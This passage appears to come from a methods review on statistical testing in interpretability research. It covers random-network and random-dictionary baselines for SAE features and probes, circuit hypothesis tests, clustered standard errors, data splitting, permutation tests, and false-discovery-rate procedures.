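If the null hypothesis is true and the observed statistic is interchangeable with the $B$ null statistics, the observed statistic is equally likely to have any rank among the $B+1$ values. The chance that it is the largest is therefore $1/(B+1)$, which is also the smallest p-value the test can give. Adding 1 to the count includes the observed value in its own comparison group. Without the added 1, a feature whose statistic exceeded every null statistic would get a p-value of zero, which no finite number of draws can justify. The test is valid for any $B$, but the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048 with 20 draws and 0.0099 with 100.

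The paper applies the test to three probing tasks with 100 randomised networks each:

- Probes for sentiment in BERT beat guessing at every layer of the trained network, but none of the layers differed significantly from random ones. The effect did grow in later layers.
- Probes for parts of speech also beat a simple baseline, but only the middle layers differed significantly from random networks.
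- Probes for the latitude and longitude of place names in Pythia-160M already explained about 45% of the variance from the word embeddings alone. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers slightly improved it, and by the final layers the difference was clear.

In the part-of-speech experiment, a layer that fails the test may still contain plenty of grammatical information. Much of that information is already in the embeddings, and the test shows only whether the trained network adds to what random layers would preserve. Randomising the whole network tests whether training contributed at all, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest, as in the place-name experiment, tests what the later layers contributed.

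The number of draws also limits these results. BERT has 12 layers, and dividing the 0.05 cutoff by 12 gives 0.0042. A p-value that low requires at least 239 draws, so 100 are too few.

### What a random network can show about SAE features

SAEs give plausible results on random networks too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model then described each feature and tried to identify where it fires from the description. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. They failed only for a control in which each occurrence of a word had a new random embedding, so the network received no consistent input for that word.

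In later layers, however, features in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, while most features in random networks still responded to only one or a few. The gap in description quality was also larger in small models, and Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on one-layer models had found a clear difference. So a convincing label is poor evidence that training produced a feature, especially if the label is a single word. This makes the ablations by Cho and colleagues more informative, since a random network would also have single-word features.

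Random networks are less useful as a direct baseline for ablation. A network with random weights can't choose between "is" and "are", so there is no correct behaviour for an ablation to damage. Heap and colleagues similarly note that the loss is very poor in random networks with or without an SAE. An individual feature in the trained network's dictionary, such as feature 512, also has no counterpart in a dictionary trained on a random network. Repeating the analysis on a random network can therefore only test a property of the whole analysis, such as how many features it reports.

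### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues avoid both problems by keeping the trained network and randomising the SAE. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B while restricting what each could learn. One version freezes the feature directions at their random starting values. Another freezes the encoder weights at random values, so training adjusts only each feature's threshold and direction, not the pattern it responds to. A "soft-frozen" version lets the directions move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

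The causal editing test copied the values of selected features from one word to another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan but still treat French as the city's language. Fully trained SAEs scored about 0.72–0.74, and the paper's main comparison is between a random baseline at 0.73 and a trained SAE at 0.72.

That comparison uses the soft-frozen baseline, which isn't very random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction learned in training. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the baseline has a lot of room to learn. The score fell to 0.57–0.62 with truly fixed directions and was 0.63 with a fixed encoder, so trained SAEs do beat random ones at causal editing, though by less than one might expect. In one setting, fixed random directions predicted a concept from a single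 feature as well as trained ones did, with both scoring 0.70.

The editing score depends on many features at once, because a trained mask selects which values to copy, so it doesn't measure the effect of ablating one feature. But an SAE with fixed random directions would also be a demanding control for single-feature ablations, because its features fire sparsely and help reconstruct real activations, which a single random direction doesn't do. If ablating these features changed the target output as much as ablating learned ones, the learned directions would give the claim no extra support. Each SAE took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so the 19 random SAEs needed for a p-value of 0.05 would take about 228 hours.

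### Random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed similar tests for circuits, which are subnetworks that supposedly carry out a task. To test whether a connection in a circuit is unnecessary, they compare the effect of removing it with the effect of removing an irrelevant connection. They estimate the latter by adding a random path to the circuit, which they assume is irrelevant, then removing one of its connections and recording the change in performance. Repeating this with many random paths gives a null distribution that accounts for the damage done by removing any connection, even an irrelevant one.

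One study tested six circuits for whether each performs as well as the full model, whether removing it leaves the model unable to do the task, and whether all its connections are necessary. The two circuits that researchers had built into networks by hand passed all three tests. Of the four found in trained transformers, one passed two tests, one passed one, and two passed none.

The null hypothesis in these three tests is that the circuit is ideal, and a circuit passes when the data fail to reject it. Less data therefore makes passing easier, which is the opposite of what a test of feature relevance needs. Shi and colleagues also propose a more flexible test that avoids this problem. Its null hypothesis is that the circuit outperforms fewer than, say, 90% of random circuits at reproducing the model's behaviour, and the circuit passes only if the data reject it. For features, the corresponding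 null hypothesis is that the ablation effect exceeds fewer than 90% of control effects.

### How many null draws a dictionary needs

The limit of $1/(B+1)$ is a minor problem for one feature and a serious one for a dictionary. Comparing a feature with 500 random directions can give a p-value as low as 0.002, which is plenty for a single test. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard rule for controlling the false discovery rate, can report $k$ of $m$ features at level $q$ only if their p-values are all at most $kq/m$. This requires

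$$B + 1 \ge \frac{m}{kq}$$

For 16,384 features and $q = 0.05$, reporting one feature requires at least 327,679 null draws for that feature. Reporting 100 requires about 3,276 draws for each, and each of the 100 must exceed all of its controls. Since the researcher doesn't know in advance which features will pass, a simple design would run all the draws for every feature. That is about 54 million control ablations to report 100 features and 5.4 billion to report one, with each ablation averaged over many prompts.

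Stopping early reduces the number of controls needed. A researcher can draw controls until ten have effects at least as large as the feature's, and if this happens on draw $L$, the p-value is $10/L$. With a maximum of 3,276 draws, an irrelevant feature needs about 70 on average, and only features with unusually large effects need thousands.

The flexible null hypothesis from the circuit tests needs far fewer draws but supports a much weaker claim. If a feature's effect exceeded at most 90% of control effects, the chance that it would exceed the effects of all $n$ independent controls would be at most $0.9^n$. Exceeding 121 controls therefore gives a p-value below $0.05/16{,}384$, which is enough to report a single feature. But even if the features were no different from the controls, about 10% of them, or 1,638 features, would truly have effects above the 90th percentile. A test with enough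 draws would correctly report most of them, so the list would not show that the features differ from the controls. Raising the threshold to the 99.9th percentile reduces the number of such features to about 16 but increases the required draws to 12,694.

Drawing more random directions does not fix a weak baseline. With 327,679 uniformly random directions, a researcher could get extremely small p-values for a large part of the dictionary, because most active features make longer edits than those directions do.

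### Why a dictionary can't be its own baseline

The limited number of real features also restricts their use as controls. Suppose a researcher divides the dictionary into groups of 201 features with similar firing rates and strengths, and compares each feature with the other 200 in its group. If there are no ties, one feature in each group gets the smallest possible p-value, 1/201, another gets 2/201, and so on up to 1. The p-values are evenly spread regardless of the features' effects, so the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure selects no features at $q = 0.05$, even if half of the dictionary is relevant.

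*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* compares a selected set of enriched features with controls enriched for other concepts. The comparison works because something other than the ablation effect separates the two groups. A study of a whole dictionary, however, needs controls from outside it, such as size-matched directions or features from a random dictionary.

### Pooling nulls across features

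A cheaper way to get small p-values is to let all features share their null draws. With $B$ controls for each of $m$ features, the pooled p-value is

$$p_i = \frac{1 + \#\{(j,b) : T_{jb} \ge T_i\}}{1 + mB}$$

where $T_{jb}$ is the effect of control $b$ for feature $j$. Twenty controls per feature give 327,680 draws for a dictionary of 16,384, which is just enough to report a single feature.

Pooling controls across features requires an irrelevant feature to be exchangeable with every other feature's controls, not only its own. Exchangeable here means that swapping their labels wouldn't change the distribution of the results. This stronger assumption is unlikely to hold, since features differ greatly in how often and how strongly they fire.

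Suppose 10% of the features are very active, and their controls have effects with a standard deviation of 1. For the other 90%, the standard deviation is 0.1. All the control effects are normally distributed around zero. A pooled p-value of 0.001 then corresponds to an effect of about 2.33, and nearly all the control effects above this come from the active group. An irrelevant active feature exceeds this threshold 1% of the time, ten times as often as it should. A quiet feature would need an effect 23 times the standard deviation of its own controls, so the test would miss almost every quiet feature that matters. The problem is easy to overlook because the total number of false positives is still about right if irrelevant features have the same mix of activity, even though the false positives are all active features.

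Pooling only among similar features is safer. With 16 groups of 1,024 features and 20 controls per feature, each group has 20,480 draws, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/20,481. The procedure can then report features only if at least 16 pass, which is a modest requirement for a large study.

Alternatively, the researcher can put all effects on a common scale before pooling, by subtracting the mean of a feature's controls and dividing by their standard deviation. With twenty controls, the estimate of that standard deviation has an error of about 16% for normally distributed effects, and more if a few controls have very large effects. Each control must be rescaled in the same way, using the mean and standard deviation of the other controls. Otherwise an extreme control inflates its own standard deviation, the null distribution is too narrow, and irrelevant features pass too often. Rescaling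 can't correct for differences in the shape of the distributions. A feature that fires on three prompts will usually have more extreme standardised effects than one that fires on 300, so it is still worth grouping features by firing rate first.

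## Samples, clustering and data splits in testing one feature

A p-value depends on the number of independent observations as well as the control. An ablation study usually has far fewer independent observations than ablations.

### Where the randomness comes from

All the randomness in an ablation estimate comes from sampling prompts, token positions within them and, in resample ablation, donors, because the network itself adds none. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a language-model evaluation as random draws from a larger, unseen population. Prompts in an ablation study can be treated the same way, and the standard error then describes how much the average effect would vary between samples of prompts.

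With $n$ independent prompts and $K$ fresh donors for each, the variance of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{prompts}} + \frac{V_{\text{donors}}}{K}\right)$$

where $V_{\text{prompts}}$ is the variance of the effect between prompts and $V_{\text{donors}}$ is the average variance between donors on one prompt. Miller derives this formula for models that answer each question several times. More donors reduce only the second term, so once that term is small, it's better to spend computing time on new prompts. The $K$ results for one prompt still count as one observation.

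Every draw uses the same network and SAE, so a small p-value supports a claim about that network, that SAE and that kind of prompt. To generalise over SAE training runs, researchers need several SAEs and must treat each one as a single observation. If an effect has the same sign in all four SAEs tested, the p-value from a one-sided sign test is still 1/16, however many prompts each SAE was tested on.

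### Why tokens are not independent units

Tokens in one text share a topic, an author and often the same words, so ablation effects within the text tend to be similar. If each sequence has $m$ tokens, and the effects at two tokens of the same sequence have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is larger than for independent tokens by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

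With 100 sequences of 100 tokens and a correlation of 0.1 between tokens in the same sequence, the design effect is $1 + 99 \times 0.1 = 10.9$. The 10,000 tokens give about as much information as 917 independent tokens, and a standard error that ignores the clustering is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{10.9} \approx 3.3$.

This mistake does the most harm in large studies. The strict cutoff for 16,384 tests is about 4.5 standard errors. If the standard errors are 3.3 times too small, an irrelevant feature passes when its average is 1.4 true standard errors above zero, which happens about 8.5% of the time. Roughly 1,400 irrelevant features would then pass a correction that should let through an average of 0.05.

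The correlation in this example is invented, but Miller found errors of a similar size in real evaluations. Correct standard errors were 3.05 times the naive ones for DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and 1.88 times for MGSM, which translates the same maths problems into many languages. For RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. The size of the problem therefore has to be estimated from the data. Miller's clustered standard error does this:

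$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (d_{i} - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, and the inner sum adds the deviations within sequence $c$ before the total is squared. Ten tokens in the same sequence that are each 0.1 above the average contribute $(10 \times 0.1)^2 = 1$, whereas squaring each deviation before adding would give 0.1.

A simpler method is to average the effects within each sequence and treat the averages as the data. This gives every sequence the same weight, while pooling tokens gives more weight to sequences where the feature fires often, so the two methods can estimate different quantities. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, handles paired and clustered data using a table of individual items, a layout that also fits ablation results.

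Clustering can leave a feature with almost no independent data. In the Pythia study, all 140 occurrences of the "send" in "Townsend" came from one article, so they are close to a single observation if the claim is about text in general.

### Prompt templates and the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Many ablation studies generate prompts by filling a few templates with different words. This can lead to an error that psychologists call the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", which Herbert Clark described in 1973. Researchers make this error when they test a small sample of words on many people, calculate uncertainty only from the variation between people, and then draw conclusions about the language. To generalise beyond those words, they have to treat words as a random factor, which *Intuitive Logic Revisited* describes as one whose levels are a sample from a larger population.

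Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with linguistic materials and found that ignoring variation between items could, in extreme cases, raise the false positive rate to at least ten times the intended rate. Running one analysis over people and another over items is common but doesn't fully solve the problem. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* notes that this practice fails to keep the false positive rate at its nominal level, and recommends a single model that includes both sources of variation.

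In an ablation study, the two sources are usually the templates and the words that fill them. If every one of $W$ words appears in every one of $T$ templates, the variance of the average effect is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{TW}$$

where $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_W$ describe how much the effect varies between templates and between words, and $\sigma_e$ covers the rest. Suppose there are 7 templates and 100 names, with $\sigma_T = \sigma_W = 0.1$ and $\sigma_e = 0.2$. The correct standard error is 0.040, but treating the 700 prompts as independent gives 0.009. Even with unlimited names, the standard error can't fall below $0.1/\sqrt{7} \approx 0.038$.

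These numbers of templates are realistic. Guo and colleagues built 1,996 prompts for their name-choosing task from 7 templates, and all their subtraction prompts from one. They compute their intervals as if groups of prompts with the same task, answer and length were independent, and leave clustering by template to future work. If the 7 templates are the units, the smallest possible p-value from a one-sided sign test is $1/2^7 = 1/128$. With one template, the data can support a claim about subtraction in that wording, but they contain no information about how the effect varies with wording.

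### Four tests for one feature

After choosing the independent units, which may be prompts, sequences or templates, a researcher subtracts the control's average drop from the feature's within each unit. Testing these paired differences is more precise than comparing two separate groups of prompts. If the two drops have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference.

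| Test | Main assumption | When the feature rarely fires | When a few effects are extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | The average is roughly normal | The p-value can be much too small | One outlier can hide a consistent effect |
| Sign-flip permutation | Under the null, differences are symmetric around zero | Valid, but very small p-values are out of reach | Valid, but a large outlier dominates the result |
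| Cluster bootstrap | There are many independent clusters | Intervals are unreliable | Extremes missing from the sample stay missing |
| Signed-rank test | Under the null, differences are symmetric around zero | Valid, with the same limit as sign-flipping | Outliers have limited influence |

The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error and compares the result with a t-distribution. Miller recommends normal approximations for large samples and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in simple designs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against these approximations for samples of fewer than a few hundred data points. For a sparse feature, even a few hundred prompts may not be enough, because the accuracy of the approximation depends mainly on how many of them the feature fires on. If the difference is the same positive number on 3 prompts and zero on the other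 997, the t-test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.042. Yet if positive and negative differences were equally likely, all three would be positive with probability 1/8.

The sign-flip test avoids the normal approximation. If the feature and the control are interchangeable on every unit, swapping them only reverses the sign of the difference. The test therefore works as follows:

1. Add up the observed differences.
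2. Reverse their signs in every possible combination and record each total.
3. Take the share of totals at least as large as the observed one. This share is the p-value.

If there are too many combinations to list, the researcher can draw some at random and use the Monte Carlo p-value from the comparison with randomised networks.

In a cluster bootstrap, the researcher draws whole clusters with replacement, as many as the original sample has, recalculates the average, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of these averages gives a confidence interval. But if a feature fires in only 3 of 100 sequences, about 5% of the resamples contain none of the three and give an average of exactly zero, however large the effect is.

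The signed-rank test replaces the sizes of the differences with their ranks before flipping signs. It reduces the influence of outliers but no longer tests the average. Two invented samples of 20 prompts show how much the methods can disagree:

| Differences | Average | t-test p | Sign-flip p | Signed-rank p | Bootstrap averages at or below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 0.1, one of 5 | 0.345 | 0.09 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0% |
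| 19 of 0.1, one of −5 | −0.155 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.0002 | 64% |

In the first sample, the outlier supports the claim but inflates the standard error so much that the t-test isn't significant. In the second, the signed-rank test gives strong evidence of a positive effect even though the average is negative. Both results are correct, but only the average matches an estimand defined as an average effect.

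The sign-flip test on unit averages is a good default for a matched-control comparison. It's less suitable for a minimum-effect test, which subtracts $\delta$ from every difference. Every prompt where the feature is inactive then has the value $-\delta$, so the differences are no longer symmetric. The researcher can restrict the claim to prompts where the feature fires, or use a clustered confidence interval if there are enough clusters.

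### How many prompts a rare feature needs

When all $k$ nonzero differences are positive, only one of the $2^k$ sign combinations gives a total as large as the observed one, so the p-value is $2^{-k}$. The strict cutoff for a dictionary of 16,384 features is $0.05/16{,}384 \approx 0.000003$. With 18 agreeing prompts the p-value is 0.0000038, slightly above the cutoff, and with 19 it is 0.0000019. A feature therefore needs at least 19 independent prompts with an effect, all in the same direction, to pass. If one prompt disagrees, the coin-toss test needs 23 in total.

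Prompts where the difference is zero don't help, because reversing the sign of zero changes nothing. With size-matched directions as controls, this includes every prompt where the feature is inactive. Getting 19 useful prompts on average takes a sample of about 1,900 if the feature fires on 1% of prompts, and about 19,000 if it fires on 0.1%.

The tiny p-value also depends on the symmetry assumption. Suppose the difference is 0.1 on 98% of prompts where the feature fires and −4.9 on the other 2%, so that its average is exactly zero. A sample of 19 such prompts will miss the rare negative values 68% of the time and then give a p-value of 0.0000019. No test can detect an extreme effect that isn't in the sample, so it's safer to read such a result as evidence about the typical direction of the effect.

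Guo and colleagues simulated data with sparse features, using the same group sizes as in their study, and calculated how often their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value. Coverage was about 94% for the estimated effect of an ablation. It was only 82–84% for the Stein residual, the part of a probe's error that comes from a curved output function, because sparse features give heavy-tailed estimates. The simulations treated the groups as independent, so the 94% figure doesn't account for clustering by template.

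### Choosing on one part of the data and testing on another

All four tests assume that the researcher chose the feature without looking at the effects being tested. Suppose none of 16,384 features has an effect, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.03, as it would with 100 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.3. The largest estimate will be about four standard errors above zero, or 0.12 logits, which exceeds the minimum effect of 0.1 used earlier. Neuroscientists use the term "circular analysis" for selecting a result and evaluating it on the same data.

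Data splitting prevents researchers from testing a feature on the same prompts they used to choose it. They use one part of the prompts to choose the feature, its label, the expected direction of its effect, the controls, the thresholds and the ablation type, and the other part for a single test. They should also fix the sample size in advance, because stopping as soon as the p-value looks good requires a different kind of test.

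Researchers should choose how to split the data based on the claim they want to test. Guo and colleagues split their prompts at random and removed ten evaluation prompts that also appeared in the selection set. Both sets still contain prompts from the same templates, so good evaluation results support a claim about new prompts in familiar wording. To test a claim about new wordings, researchers have to keep all prompts from the same template in one set. Likewise, when the units are token positions, they have to keep all positions from the same document in one set to test a claim about new documents.

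Splitting the data leaves fewer prompts for the test, but the test may also need fewer. If the first part narrows 16,384 features to 100, the strict cutoff on the second part is $0.05/100 = 0.0005$. A sign-flip test can reach this cutoff with 11 prompts if their effects all have the same sign. A feature that fires on 24 independent prompts could therefore pass after an even split, which leaves 12 prompts for testing.

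### Rules fixed in advance in a neutrino model

A study from particle physics shows what a full protocol can look like. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, analysed a network that reconstructs the direction of neutrinos from light pulses in IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice. They trained an SAE with 1,024 features and divided a million simulated events into five parts:

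| Share of events | Use |
|---|---|
| 75% | Training the SAE |
| 10% | Checking its reconstructions and choosing its settings |
| 7% | Finding candidate features |
| 6% | Confirming what the candidates respond to |
| 2% | Intervening on the features |

The researchers fixed the rules for each stage before running it on held-out data. To become a main candidate, a feature had to separate two kinds of event with a score of at least 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also had to pass controls such as matching the events on total charge and number of pulses. They then evaluated the same feature on the next part of the data without reselecting features or adjusting thresholds.

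For the interventions, they compared each feature with 20 others of similar firing rate:

$$z = \frac{\text{effect} - \text{mean of the control effects}}{\text{standard deviation of the control effects}}$$

They counted a feature as causal for the network's direction estimate only if removing it increased the error by at least 0.05° on the relevant events, with $z \ge 2$ both for this increase and for its excess over the increase on other events. A feature for bright, clean events failed this test because removing it changed the error by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for the controls.

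The researchers then trained a second output on the same activations to predict how large the direction error would be. For this output, the rule required a change of at least 0.02 in the predicted log error and $|z| \geq 2$. Removing the same feature raised the prediction by 0.31, and the result held in all four SAEs trained from different random seeds. A feature can therefore be relevant to one output and irrelevant to another, even when both read the same activations.

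The fixed minimum mattered most for a feature that responds to noise-prone pulses. Removing this feature changed the prediction by −0.059 in the main SAE and by −0.011 and −0.015 in two others. The fourth SAE had no equivalent feature. All three changes have the expected sign, so someone who chose a threshold after seeing the results could have called this a replication. Under the fixed minimum, the result held in only one of the three SAEs, the main one.

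The requirement that $z \ge 2$ is less strict than the rest of the protocol. If control effects are normally distributed, a feature no different from its 20 controls will pass about 3% of the time. That rate is reasonable for a few candidates that have already passed other tests, but applying the requirement alone to all 1,024 features would let through more than 30 by chance.

### Screening with gradients

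Screening with gradient estimates is safe when it uses different prompts from the final test. The researcher can then apply any selection rule and correct only for the features that remain. An inaccurate screen reduces power but doesn't create false positives.

Screening features on the same prompts used to test them can produce too many false positives. Where gradient estimates nearly match real effects, as they do for SAE features in GPT-2, choosing the largest estimates is almost the same as choosing the largest effects. Suppose no feature matters and a researcher keeps the top 100 of 16,384, then runs exact ablations on the same prompts with a cutoff of $0.05/100$. About 8 features will pass, compared with an intended average of 0.05. Correcting for all 16,384 features solves this, because screening can then only reduce the number of features that pass.

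Some screens can safely use the test prompts. A sign-flip test remains valid after a researcher drops features with few nonzero differences or with small absolute differences. Reversing signs changes neither quantity, so the same features would pass the screen under every sign combination. This isn't true of a screen that selects features with a large positive average, because reversing signs can change the average.

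A screen can also miss relevant features, especially in models like Gemma, where gradients predict effect sizes poorly. If the claim is about the output in general, a screen can instead use the sensitivity formula from *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*. For small edits, the measured change was within 23% of what the formula predicted.

Exact ablations on a random sample of the rejected features show how much the screen misses. If none of 300 sampled features has a meaningful effect, the 95% upper limit on the share of rejected features that do have one is about 1%. For a dictionary of 16,384 features, that could still be around 160 missed features.

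### How much the selected components vary

Even with valid tests, another sample of prompts may lead to a different selection. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for circuits. When they calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. With gradient estimates, it often exceeded the mean.

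One connection can still be tested despite this variation. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the standard deviation equals the mean. The variation is a greater problem when researchers apply a cutoff to thousands of averages to produce a list of connections, because a small change in an average can move a connection across the cutoff.

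Méloux and colleagues resampled their data 100 times and repeated the whole circuit search each time, using gradient methods on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared pairs of circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The average was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. The circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2.

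Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher average overlap, 0.799, but the prompts for subject–verb agreement, one of the three tasks, weren't paraphrased. The two averages therefore cover different tasks and don't establish that circuits are more sensitive to sampling than to wording.

Changing the method had larger effects. In a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to produce a later year than the one in the prompt, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet their outputs differed from the full model's about equally often, on 19% and 20% of inputs. Resampling prompts can't reveal this uncertainty, because every resample uses the same settings.

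Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from the possibility that several circuits explain the behaviour equally well. Their results are compatible with that possibility but don't prove it, because limited data or a few borderline connections could also change which connections are selected. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. For a list of SAE features, reporting how often each feature is selected would be more informative, because a single average can't separate features that appear in nearly every resample from borderline ones.

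## Controlling false discoveries across thousands of features

With a valid p-value for every feature, a researcher still has to decide how small a p-value must be for the feature to go on the list. Let $R$ be the number of features on the list and $V$ the number of those whose null hypothesis is true. The two error rates are then

$$\text{FWER} = P(V \ge 1), \qquad \text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right]$$

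The fraction inside the expectation is the false discovery proportion (FDP), the share of false positives on one actual list. Researchers can't observe it, and controlling the FDR only limits its average over repetitions of the study with new prompts. An FDR of 5% could mean that every repetition produces a list that is 5% false, or that 95 repetitions in 100 produce no false positives and the other five produce only false positives. So an FDR of 5% doesn't guarantee that at most 5% of the features on a particular list are false.

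If no feature matters, every list that isn't empty is entirely false, and the two error rates are equal.

### Five procedures and one list of p-values

All five procedures start by sorting the $m$ p-values, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$, and use a target error rate $\alpha$:

- Bonferroni: report every feature with $p \le \alpha/m$.
- Holm: compare $p_{(1)}$ with $\alpha/m$, $p_{(2)}$ with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on. Stop at the first p-value above its cutoff and report the features before it.
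- Benjamini–Hochberg (BH): find the largest rank $k$ with $p_{(k)} \le k\alpha/m$ and report the first $k$ features.
- Benjamini–Yekutieli: run BH at the lower level $\alpha/H_m$, where $H_m = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}$.
- Storey: estimate the share of true null hypotheses as $\hat\pi_0 = \frac{1 + \#\{p > \lambda\}}{m(1-\lambda)}$, often with $\lambda = 0.5$, and run BH at level $\alpha/\hat\pi_0$.

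Bonferroni and Holm control the FWER however the tests depend on each other. The other three control the FDR. Here are the cutoffs for ten features at $\alpha = 0.05$:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | BH | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
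| 4 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.038 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |

BH selects eight features, while Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Yekutieli each select three. Because BH selects every feature up to the largest rank that passes, it can select a feature whose p-value is above the cutoff for its own rank. For example, if the fifth p-value were 0.0255, BH would still select eight features.

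BH is a little stricter than necessary. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* explains that with independent tests, BH keeps the FDR at $\alpha$ times the share of true nulls, and that adaptive methods estimate this share to regain some power. Storey's estimate uses the fact that p-values of true nulls are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of them should exceed 0.5. None of the ten p-values does, which gives $\hat\pi_0 = 0.2$ and a list of nine features. But ten tests are far too few for this estimate, since a single p-value above 0.5 would double it.

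Storey's method usually gains little in ablation studies. If 200 of 16,384 features matter, 98.8% of the null hypotheses are true, so the cutoff can rise by only about 1%. A minimum-effect test also gives p-values near 1 for features with tiny effects, which raises the estimated share of true nulls and can remove that gain.

The choice between the two error rates depends on how the researcher will use the list of significant features. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used the Holm correction on their 24,576 features because they planned to compare each significant feature with its description, and thought a stricter error rate would suit this better than a looser one that gave a longer list. The FDR is more suitable when the list as a whole matters, for example when a researcher wants candidates for further testing.

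### Why ablation tests depend on each other

A study usually measures all its features on the same prompts, so the errors in their estimated effects are correlated. Subtracting the effect of one shared control from every feature's effect also introduces correlation. If all the effects have the same variance and are otherwise uncorrelated, any two of the differences have a correlation of 0.5.

Correlations can also be negative. Suppose ablating a "plural" feature lowers the logit of "are", while ablating a "singular" feature raises it. Both effects are larger on prompts where the later layers react strongly to grammatical number. A sample with too many of these prompts makes the estimated change in the logit too low for the first feature and too high for the second.

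The signs matter because the proofs for BH cover only some kinds of dependence. BH controls the FDR if the p-values of the true nulls are independent of each other and of all other p-values. It also controls the FDR under positive regression dependence, which roughly means that a higher p-value for one true null never makes the other p-values tend to be lower. One-sided tests on normally distributed estimates meet this condition if no true null's estimate is negatively correlated with any other estimate. The plural and singular features can violate that requirement.

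BH can fail to control the FDR for two-sided tests on correlated normal statistics, although many statisticians believed for about twenty years that it always did. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, gave a counterexample that GPT-5.6 Pro found in about 90 minutes. In the example, a hidden common factor moves the true nulls one way and the real effects the other, and the FDR is above 0.0104 when BH is run at a level of 0.01.

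That excess is tiny, but larger ones are possible. Lei (2026) proved in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* that at a level of 0.05, the worst-case FDR is at least 0.063 for two-sided tests and 0.081 for one-sided tests. The one-sided bound comes from a construction with positive correlations among the true nulls and negative correlations between the true nulls and the real effects.

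Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, proved that the false discovery rate for normally distributed estimates also has an upper limit that doesn't grow with the number of tests. For two-sided tests at 0.05, Wei's formula gives a limit of 0.41, so the true worst case is between 0.063 and 0.41.

### The price of a fully general guarantee

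The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure controls the FDR under any dependence by running BH at the target level divided by $H_m = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, where $m$ is the number of tests. For 16,384 tests, $H_m$ is about 10.3, so a target of 0.05 becomes 0.0049. To report 100 features, the researcher needs the 100th smallest p-value to be at most 0.00003, compared with 0.0003 for BH. The e-BH procedure avoids dividing by $H_m$, but it needs e-values instead of p-values.

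The general correction is often much too strict. *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* (Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark in which the correction's actual FDR was often below 1% at a nominal 5%, and it found 30% fewer of the real effects than BH did.

BH usually controls the FDP on average. In *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, Sun (2026) applied it at a level of 0.1 to 1,000 datasets that combined simulated effects with the real correlations among 10,000 genes. The average FDP was 0.080, below the target. Sun explains that when a sample makes irrelevant genes look extreme, total discoveries tend to rise along with the false ones, which stabilises the average.

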